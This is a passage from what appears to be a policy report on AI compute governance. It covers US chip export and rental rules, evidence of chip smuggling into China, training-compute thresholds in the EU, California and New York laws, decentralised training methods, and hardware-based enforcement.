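The rule exempts recommendation systems, subject to reporting, if the AI only ranks, filters or suggests products and posts. This suits Chinese shopping and social media companies with large foreign businesses. But the same chips can train a language model, and an operator would have to look at the customer's workload to tell the two uses apart. The rule makes operators and exporters responsible for "robust due diligence", including on indirect owners.

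BIS estimates that the whole rule will add about 970 reports a year and 440 hours of paperwork, at a cost of $16,720. That is about 27 minutes a report, which may be fair for filling in a form, but tracing who ultimately owns a cloud customer will surely take much longer.

The second main change is that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company in Singapore can therefore receive chips without this licence, but the rule on Chinese customers still applies to it. The change restores a small part of the Diffusion Rule's logic but applies it to five countries instead of more than a hundred. The same document formally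 removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

BIS also says that its existing rules already covered a data centre if a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about earlier deployments significant but contestable. BIS's own statements in 2009 and 2014 give reason to contest them. If BIS is right, companies that thought they were renting legally could now face penalties.

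One large gap remains. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Export controls don't cover the chips in those data centres because the chips never leave the country.

The market reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries, that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused related loans. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) says the firm was tracking $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers had delayed or cancelled since the rule. The figure covers barely two weeks, and some of that business may resume once operators have licences or other tenants.

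### How many chips reached China illegally

Renting was a legal way around the controls. Smuggling is an illegal one, and estimates of its scale vary enormously.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because very little of the trade can be observed directly. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to identify at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips that had reached China in the three months after the H20 ban. This evidence is better, but the figure is a minimum because reporters can count only the deals they find.

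Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis give a much higher estimate, writing that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At the same computing power per watt as the American sites in the earlier table, that would be roughly 1.2 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's sales data imply that Chinese companies owned about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, so the true total could be more than double the recorded one.

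Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Most of that gap could exist without any crime, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. A server made in Taiwan and shipped to China through Malaysia appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan but in Taiwan's as an export to Malaysia, whether or not it contains a restricted chip.

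The prices are more informative. Servers entering China from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average declared value of $350,000 to $450,000 in 2026, far more than an ordinary server costs and about the price of one with eight advanced AI chips. Customs values don't show whether a server was smuggled or licensed, but the January rule requires tests before export from the United States, so licensed H200s shouldn't normally arrive from Malaysia.

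Nanos and colleagues put this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 a server, that is 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if each holds eight. At the power draw of an H100 server, with some allowance for newer models, these servers would account for only a fraction of the estimated 1.5 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate depends on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. The article calls smuggling "undeniable", which seems right, but its estimate of the total is much less certain.

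### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed case

American prosecutors have brought cases of very different sizes. In November 2025 the Justice Department charged four people in Florida over a scheme that sent 400 A100s to China, and said agents had stopped further shipments of H100s and H200s. The next month it announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. In March 2026 it charged three people linked to the server manufacturer Supermicro, including a co-founder, over servers worth about $2.5 billion that had gone to a buyer in South-East Asia. It alleged that many of the servers were then sent on to China.

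At around $30,000 each, the chips in the Texas case numbered about 5,000, a few percent of the think tank's central estimate for 2024. If that estimate is roughly right, only a small part of the smuggling has reached the courts. The Supermicro case suggests that a few large buyers may matter more than many small smugglers, which would help enforcement, since large buyers are easier to find.

The case that has attracted the most attention involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. According to statements from the Justice and Commerce departments reported by EconoTimes, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after it identified possible diversion. It asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents visited a site in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

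The departments' account doesn't establish whether Megaspeed's chips went to China, or how many did. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, some of which may have put chips in China.

Democrats on two House committees want to know whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether anyone halted the inquiry. They gave the Commerce Department until 1 December to provide its records. In its public statement, the Justice Department did not accuse Nvidia or Commerce officials of wrongdoing.

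The law makes the case harder to judge. Nvidia needed no special licence for an ordinary sale to Singapore before November 2026. It would have been illegal for Megaspeed to send the chips to China, but it may have been legal to keep them in South-East Asia and rent them to Chinese developers, who would have got much the same computing power either way.

### What Chinese developers have lost

By late 2026 Chinese developers were short of advanced chips. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported in early November that Nvidia's cloud partners faced a quota of 51% non-Chinese customers. On the black market, the price of a rack of B300s, one of Nvidia's newest chips, had surged to $2.8 million, and Chinese-made chips were also scarce.

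Developers have said the same for years. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented chips.

Longer gaps between releases would matter even if each new model were as good as before. Suppose a developer releases a model every six months, and each is six months behind the frontier when it appears. Just before the next release, the developer is a year behind. With a year between releases, it would be up to 18 months behind. But the forecast comes from one company, and the rule allows for licences and smaller amounts of rented compute, so Moonshot may not lose all its rented compute. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to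 move training to China and keep running their models overseas.

So far the shortage has not produced a large lag in released models. In a letter to the Commerce Department on 12 November, a group of senators cited estimates that China's frontier AI trails America's by six to nine months. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, are about four months behind the best closed ones. These figures compare different sets of models, and neither includes models that American companies have built but not released. Still, the lag is much smaller than one might expect given that Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI compute.

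The small lag has several possible explanations. Chinese developers rented chips abroad, bought smuggled ones and stockpiled others before each rule took effect. They probably learned a good deal from the outputs of American models. They also found efficient methods, partly because they had to. Algorithmic progress also means that matching an existing model takes less compute than building the first of its kind. The first two explanations mean that the controls had gaps, while the last two would apply even if the controls had been perfect.

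### What would have happened without the controls

Nobody can observe how many AI chips China would have bought without the controls, but Nvidia's sales allow a crude estimate. China used to account for 20 to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre sales. If Chinese companies had kept buying a fifth of the world's AI chips, they would have owned about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 instead of about 1 million.

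Even this estimate is shaky. Chinese cloud companies have spent less than American ones, partly because of slower growth at home, so they might not have kept up that share. Nvidia could not have made many more chips, so a larger share for China would have left fewer for other buyers. Beijing would probably have pushed its companies towards domestic suppliers eventually, as it did when Washington offered the H20 and H200. The estimate also leaves out rented and smuggled chips, which narrowed the gap by an unknown amount.

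Timing makes the effects even harder to separate. A cluster lasts for several years, so models from 2024 and early 2025 were often trained on chips that Nvidia had sold legally in 2023. DeepSeek-V3 is therefore a poor test of the 2023 rule. The controls on chipmaking equipment began in the same month as the chip controls, and nobody has found a way to measure their effects separately.

Critics have a strong case even if the controls have had some effect. Four years of controls have lost the United States much goodwill for a lead that may amount to half a year, in a technology whose older capabilities keep getting cheaper. The rules first covered shipments to China and have steadily expanded to cover shipments to Singapore and the ownership of cloud customers, much as Mueller predicted. Each extension gives other countries a reason to look for suppliers outside American control. Huawei and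 Cambricon gained customers who would have preferred Nvidia. Beijing calls the latest rule "economic coercion", and some of America's partners thought the Diffusion Rule treated them as suspects.

Defenders reply that the six-month lag arose under weak controls. The government allowed sales of the H800 for most of a year and the H20 for more than a year, and allowed rentals until November 2026. If Chinese developers stayed close only because of those gaps, closing them should widen the lag. The black market also supports the defenders' case, since buyers wouldn't pay $2.8 million for a rack, and smugglers wouldn't risk prison to supply it, if a Huawei system would do as well. The lag in the best released model also understates the difference in scale, because a country with less compute can run fewer experiments and serve fewer users, however good its best model is.

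The controls probably did limit the quantity of compute in China, as their defenders say, given the shortages, high prices and developers' own complaints, though probably, as the critics say, not enough to keep any particular capability from China for long. Excludability has been lower in practice than the "high" rating implies. Governments could stop Nvidia's open sales to China within weeks. They had much less success with chips that had already gone to a third country, and until November 2026 they made little attempt to stop anyone from renting chips.

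The next year should provide better evidence. If the November rule works and Moonshot's forecast is right, Chinese releases should become less frequent or fall further behind during 2027. If neither happens, it will be much harder to attribute the controls' limited effect to loopholes.

### Bills before Congress

An interim rule can be withdrawn as easily as the Diffusion Rule was, so some members of Congress want a firmer legal basis for the controls. Nanos and colleagues identify two bills as likely next steps. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would state in law that export controls cover remote use of chips as well as their shipment. That would remove the doubt left by BIS's 2009 opinion and could allow rules on data centres inside the United States. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to control chipmaking equipment as strictly as the United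 States does. Other proposals would require chips to report their location.

Neither had become law by early December. The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) reported on 3 December that Congress was considering adding stricter chip controls to the annual defence bill. Congress has to pass that bill every year, which makes it a good way to get other measures enacted, but inclusion is far from certain. In December 2025 Congress left out the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chip companies to offer their products to American customers before selling them to China.

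President Trump's position is hard to predict. On 20 November, a day after the rule took effect, he said the United States was not allowing any data centres to go into other countries "because China will take all of them", though the rule contains no such ban. EconoTimes reports that he promised "tremendous penalties" without giving details and said he had not yet briefed his officials. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

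## Legal practice: training compute as a regulatory threshold

Export officials can count chips in a warehouse, but laws on AI developers mostly use training compute, and the finished model contains no record of it. A file of 405 billion weights is the same size whether the developer trained the model on one trillion tokens or fifteen. A government that sets a compute threshold therefore has to rely on the developer's records or on an estimate.

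### The laws and their numbers

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) traces the first regulatory threshold based on training compute to President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The European Union, California and New York followed.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about current and planned training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
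| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

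Under EU law, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. General-purpose models carry duties on documentation and copyright, which are lighter than the duties for systemic-risk models. The guidelines don't bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

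The Commission can now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before these powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

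According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, California's law covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It puts extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework, on those developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The legislature raised that revenue threshold from $100 million in an earlier draft to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly analysis. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law.

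### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI keeps the closest thing to a full count of models trained with at least 10^25 operations, though its list stops in mid-2025. It has 33 models from a dozen developers, 19 of them from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Another 22 models were too close to the threshold to classify. Only two were above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Grok 4 also exceeded 10^26 soon afterward.

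Nobody seems to have published a full count for late 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. The Commission's unit, at its present size, would then have three to eight models per staff member.

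These counts are uncertain because developers rarely publish how much compute they used for training. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. It works backwards from benchmark scores for many of the others, and when it tried this on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the 10^26 threshold, while the figures in Mertens and colleagues imply about 4 × 10^27, which is roughly sixty times higher and above the threshold.

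Even a developer's own statement can leave it unclear whether a model crosses the threshold. Inflection, an American start-up, reported that Inflection-2 took 10^25 operations, exactly the EU's figure. It then said that Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold, but Epoch AI put Inflection-2.5 on the list anyway because it outperformed Inflection-2.

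Brookings, a Washington think tank, stated in its account of SB 53 that no current model met California's threshold and that the threshold was several orders of magnitude above current training runs. The gap was certainly smaller than that, because Meta had come within a factor of three of the threshold in July 2024. By Epoch AI's estimates, at least one model had already met it.

The new laws won't necessarily settle such disagreements in public. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists what California's reports must contain, including release dates, languages and intended uses, but not the number of operations. A European notification must give that number to two significant figures and explain the method, but it goes to the regulator, not the public. A developer can contest its classification in the same notification, but no such dispute seems to have become public.

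### A first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They concede that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk". More compute tends to lower a model's loss, a lower loss tends to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean greater risk, but each link is loose. They would therefore use a threshold only to decide which models to examine more closely, and would then use tests of those models to determine what their developers have to do.

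For that limited purpose, they argue, compute has a combination of advantages that no other measure has. Developers plan large training runs carefully, so they know roughly how many operations a run will take before the model exists. The calculation costs almost nothing. A cloud company can check the figure against its own records without seeing the code or data. Cutting the compute to avoid the law would normally make the model worse. Because compute is expensive, small companies stay below the threshold.

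In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that compute thresholds are short-sighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and because people overestimate their ability to predict which skills will appear at which scale. Hooker also pointed out that no deployed model met the American threshold, and that regulators had passed over the harms of existing systems to focus on dangers they expected from future ones.

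Hooker's observation about deployed models stopped being true seven months later, when xAI released Grok-3. By then Trump had revoked the order. The observation isn't a strong objection in any case, because the order covered planned training and was meant to catch the next generation of models, so no deployed model would be expected to meet the threshold at first.

The claim about prediction has held up better. In late 2024, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* suggested setting a threshold above GPT-4's compute and below that expected for GPT-5. The order's threshold of 10^26 seemed to fit. But Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25, and even the comparison with Grok 4 quoted earlier implies only about 10^26. Grok 4 took perhaps five to eight times as much compute as GPT-5, yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that assessments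 didn't find it markedly better. A threshold of 10^26 may cover one of two similarly capable models but not the other.

The European threshold covers both, but it has also missed important models. V3, the base model for DeepSeek's R1, took only a third of 10^25 operations to train, so R1's post-training would have had to use twice as much compute as V3 to reach the threshold.

Heim and Koessler's claim that outsiders can check a developer's training compute figure is so far the weakest part of their case. It holds in principle when a developer rents all its chips from one cloud company, but Google and SpaceXAI own theirs, and Ansari found that regulators relied on what developers told them. Developers can measure their own training compute easily and early, as Heim and Koessler say. Sastry and colleagues rated compute highly for quantifiability, which is right for chips but right for training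 compute only when the developer is the one measuring it.

How much these errors matter depends on the duties attached to the threshold. If developers who cross it only have to send a notification, a false alarm does little harm. The EU also requires testing and risk reduction, so its mistakes matter more, although developers can argue that these duties should not apply to their model.

### Whose operations count

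Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They reasoned that scaling laws describe pre-training, and that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) usually added about 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, and recalculating the total for each version would be burdensome. This approach was sensible in 2024 but is harder to defend for models such as GPT-5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which depended heavily on post-training.

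The Commission chose to count nearly all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. A hypothetical example shows how much that choice affects the total. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active weights on 12 trillion tokens, half a trillion of them synthetic. A larger private model, with 400 billion active weights, generated ten versions of each synthetic passage, and the developer kept the best. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that score well.

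| Step | Operations | Counted by the Commission? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 12 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on 50 billion tokens | 3 × 10^22 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning: writing 2 trillion tokens of attempts and training on them | 1.6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Writing the synthetic passages that the developer kept | 4 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Writing the synthetic passages that the developer threw away | 3.6 × 10^24 | Yes |
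| Training the larger model | 5 × 10^25 | No |
| Training a separate model to score the attempts | 10^23 | No |

Pre-training alone uses 7.2 × 10^24, which is under the EU's threshold. Under the Commission's rules, the total is 1.28 × 10^25, which is over it. Without the discarded passages, the total would be 9.2 × 10^24, still under the threshold. The Commission includes them because the developer had to generate all ten versions to find the best. If it also counted the training of the larger model, the total would be about 6.3 × 10^25.

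Under that last exclusion, a developer could train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, never release it, and distil it into a smaller one that stays below 10^25. The AI Act's definition leaves out models used only for research before they reach the market, so the larger model might not be covered either. To address this problem, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

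Other rules also leave room near the line:

- The estimate may be off by 30%. A developer whose true total was 1.28 × 10^25 could report 9.9 × 10^24 in good faith and be within the margin.
- Synthetic data that anyone can download doesn't count, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. By publishing its synthetic passages, the invented developer might get back under the threshold.
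- Someone who buys answers from a rival's model should presumably count the operations that produced them, but can't calculate these without knowing the size of the rival's model.

The Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of bit length, so a developer who trains with 8-bit numbers can reach the threshold in less time than one who uses longer numbers on the same chips. The American export rules, by contrast, weight a chip's speed by bit length.

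The total can also keep growing after release. The guidelines treat all later work by the same developer as part of the same model, so a model can cross the threshold long after pre-training ends. Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1-405B that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, so hardly anyone who adapts a large model will take on these duties.

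*Beyond Training* (2026) cites Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to get frontier capabilities from a model below the threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand one it already has, or use more compute on each answer. The Commission addresses much of the reuse and expansion by counting the compute used to produce any weights a developer builds on. It does not address extra inference compute, and *Beyond Training* found no other compute-threshold law that does among those it examined.

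### Raising or lowering the number

A fixed threshold covers more companies every year, but raising it lets more capable models fall below it as algorithms improve. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argues from this dilemma that thresholds suit little beyond a temporary need, such as getting the four largest companies to talk to the government. Heim and Koessler see the same pressures, and would raise the threshold if models above it turned out to be harmless but might lower it if dangerous skills came to need less training compute.

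In Europe, the pressure has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted it higher to spare their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26, which would have removed 31 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, including both models from the French developer Mistral.

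The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but the Act contains no formula for doing so. As of April 2026, it still hadn't committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to revise the definitions, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). An earlier draft let the state's Attorney General adjust them by regulation, but legislators removed that power.

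### Other triggers

Regulators could test capabilities directly, which is closer to what they care about, but only once a model exists. Testing every new model would be expensive, and *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the cost would ruin start-ups and that most of the models tested would obviously pose no danger. A developer could also hold down a model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less capable.

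"Effective compute" is meant to fix the threshold by adjusting for better algorithms, but there is no agreed adjustment. If efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year, 10^25 operations today are equivalent to about 2.6 × 10^25 two years ago. If it improves tenfold a year, they are equivalent to 10^27. By choosing an estimate, a regulator would also be deciding which models exceed the threshold.

Revenue is much easier to check than training compute, and a company can't lower it by changing its training method. Brookings counts about five to eight companies subject to the heavier duties under California's $500 million revenue threshold. That threshold would miss a new developer with billions from investors and no sales. A threshold based on the number of users has a similar weakness, because a model has no users until its release.

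Spending comes closer to measuring what a developer can do. New York's original bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. A broader trigger based on all research spending would cover experiments as well as final training runs, and it would still work if developers shifted from pre-training to reinforcement learning. But it would only identify a company, so the regulator would still have to work out which of its models to examine, and companies can move costs between subsidiaries.

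Lawmakers have mostly combined triggers. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, required both 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. The cost test would have raised the effective threshold automatically as computing got cheaper. But developers could also have disputed the cost, since estimates vary widely. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, using what they call an optimistic rental price. At the price quoted earlier, the cost is more than $500 million.

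SB 53 uses compute to identify developers and revenue to sort them, which seems reasonable, but it doesn't address capable models trained with little compute. Under the EU's law, the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold after weighing a list of criteria, only one of which concerns compute, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes using this power on ESM3, a biology model trained with 10^24 operations. Biden's order would have covered a biological model of that size, since its threshold for such models was ten times lower. In Europe, the Commission would first have to accept that a protein model is general-purpose, although its own rule of thumb refers to language, images or video. It would then have to make the case for designating ESM3 individually. LexisNexis'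 *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission had postponed further work on the systemic-risk criteria but kept its review of the compute threshold on the year's agenda.

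## Engineering experiments: training across distant sites and rules enforced by chips

Compute thresholds, cloud records and satellite searches work best when a developer trains each frontier model on one large cluster. Engineers are now testing ways to train a model on chips hundreds or thousands of kilometres apart, which could weaken control through compute. Others are designing chips that could strengthen that control by enforcing rules after sale.

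### Letting distant chips work alone

In data parallelism, a standard way of dividing up training, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and trains on its own share of the examples. After every step, the groups exchange their proposed changes to the weights and apply the average, so the copies stay identical. Each set of changes is as large as the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that exchanging one update for DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights would take about eight days over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second. At that rate, the roughly 235,000 updates in the model's training run would have taken about 5,000 years.

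DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, makes the groups synchronise far less often. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea to federated learning, in which many consumer devices train a shared model without handing over their data. A round works like this:

1. Every group starts from the same weights, θ.
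2. Each group trains alone on its own data for H steps and ends up with its own weights, θᵣ.
3. Each group calculates its total change, Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ.
4. The groups exchange these changes, average them, and set the new shared weights to θ − α × (average of Δᵣ), where α is a step size.

In this simple version, with α = 1, the new weights are the average of the groups' weights. With H = 500, the groups communicate a five-hundredth as often, and in the original experiments this reduced quality only slightly.

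Training is somewhat less efficient this way because the copies drift apart while the groups work alone, and the inefficiency grows with the number of groups. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one group to eight had the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 groups would need about six times the compute of a single cluster to get the same result.

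Developers can also shrink each message. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each. Each number takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The software saves what it left out and adds it to later rounds. The groups also synchronised only once every 30 steps, so with both methods they exchanged roughly 4,400 times less data than in ordinary training.

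### The largest runs over the internet

Covenant-72B is a language model with 72 billion weights. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could help train it. At least 70 participants did, and each round used contributions from up to 20 of them. They trained for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results over ordinary internet connections, so the chips were working about 94.5% of the time. A validator program checked whether each contribution improved the model, and a cryptocurrency network rewarded the participants.

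Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. It scored 80.6% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, against Llama 2's 84.3%. The two models were trained on different data, so the scores don't isolate the effect of training over the internet, but they show that the method can produce a working model of this size. However, Llama 2 came out in July 2023, and *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024.

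The 6ND rule gives its training compute, and the following table compares it with other runs:

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Training compute | Where it was trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Internet, up to 112 H100s |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Internet, approved participants only |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Internet, open to anyone with the chips |
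| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | Conventional cluster |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Conventional cluster |
| Grok 4 | Not published | Not published | About 5 × 10^26 | Conventional cluster |

Covenant-72B was therefore trained with about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. Its training compute is over the European Commission's 10^23 guideline for general-purpose models but a twentieth of the threshold for systemic risk.

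Other developers claim larger runs, but they measure size by the number of weights, not by compute. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes the training of a model with 100 billion weights as an early run, but also as the largest yet over the open internet. According to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, the run used 48 A100 chips in five American data centres. At the 30% utilisation Cruz reports, those chips would need more than three years to match Covenant-72B's compute. 0G, which sells a rival system, says it had already reached 107 billion weights in 2025.

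Pluralis trained a model with 7.5 billion weights on more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs around the world. A consumer GPU has too little memory for a full copy of a large model, so developers can split the model's layers across machines and compress the intermediate results that pass between them. *Agora* (2026), which describes a system of this kind, reports that the training loss stayed close to that of a conventional run even as machines dropped out. This is still far from the frontier, but if the approach scales, Mueller's warning that compute rules would spread to ordinary computers becomes more plausible.

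Epoch AI found that the compute used in internet training projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued from December 2025, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will, because someone would have to gather the chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at its peak. That figure is rough, since Folding@home simulated proteins and AI training uses chips differently. But it suggests that volunteers could pass the European threshold while remaining far behind the leading companies, and it isn't obvious who would then notify the Commission.

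### One company or many volunteers

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two uses of these methods that people often confuse in policy debates. In "distributed" training, one organisation links several of its own data centres. In "decentralised" training, many people contribute hardware and no central organisation coordinates them.

Large companies already train models across distant sites. Google used several data centres for Gemini 1.5, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimates that sites with a combined 10 gigawatts of power could complete a training run of 5 × 10^28 operations, a hundred times Grok 4's total, in about 100 days.

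Google DeepMind has tested a version of DiLoCo suited to training across distant sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In simulations with eight data centres, the method cut the bandwidth needed from 198 gigabits a second to 0.84. In separate experiments on Google's Gemma 4 models, average benchmark accuracy was 64.1%, against 64.4% with conventional training. The sites don't have to wait for one another, so a failure at one no longer stops the rest, and they can use different generations of chips.

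Distributed training makes the size of any single site a poorer guide to what its owner can train. But each site is still large enough for satellites to find, and one company owns or rents them all and has to obey the law. Regulators can count linked sites together, as the US rule of November 2026 does.

Decentralised training is harder to govern. Kryś and colleagues point out that if no one runs the network, there is no one a regulator can order to stop. Cloud companies could detect a decentralised training run only by sharing records. Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that new methods could make frontier-scale training on dispersed hardware possible, and recommends countermeasures that include chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing.

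Covenant-72B was less decentralised than its open membership suggests. Participants passed results through Cloudflare's commercial storage service and relied on a validator to choose which contributions counted. A court could presumably have issued orders to Cloudflare or to whoever ran the validator. As of 2025, Kryś and colleagues knew of no training network that had eliminated every such point of control.

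Export controls are less affected, because low-communication training slightly increases the number of operations a model needs. Whoever has the most chips therefore keeps the advantage. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export rules could also put more weight on memory speed and the links between chips inside a server. They also see benefits in decentralised training, which could give people an alternative to a few powerful companies and let owners of private data contribute without handing the data over.

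One proposed hardware rule now looks much weaker. Ansari describes an idea that arose from a Bureau of Industry and Security consultation, to limit chips to less than one gigabyte (eight gigabits) a second when they communicate outside an approved group. The limit would obstruct conventional training but not this kind of training across distant sites, since DeepMind's links ran at no more than five gigabits a second and Covenant-72B's participants needed no more than half a gigabit.

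### Proving where a chip is

Nothing in a copied dataset or algorithm can restrict who uses it. A developer can encrypt a model's weights so that they work only on approved machines, but then the hardware in those machines enforces the restriction. A chip can contain a secret key and circuits that act on signed instructions, which are harder for its owner to copy than a file.

Some of the parts needed for chips to enforce rules already exist. Nvidia fuses keys into each H100 during manufacturing, and before the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries Nvidia's signature. Nvidia built these features for cloud customers who want to keep their data secret. Ansari reviewed the literature on twenty ways of using hardware for governance and rated each on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative".

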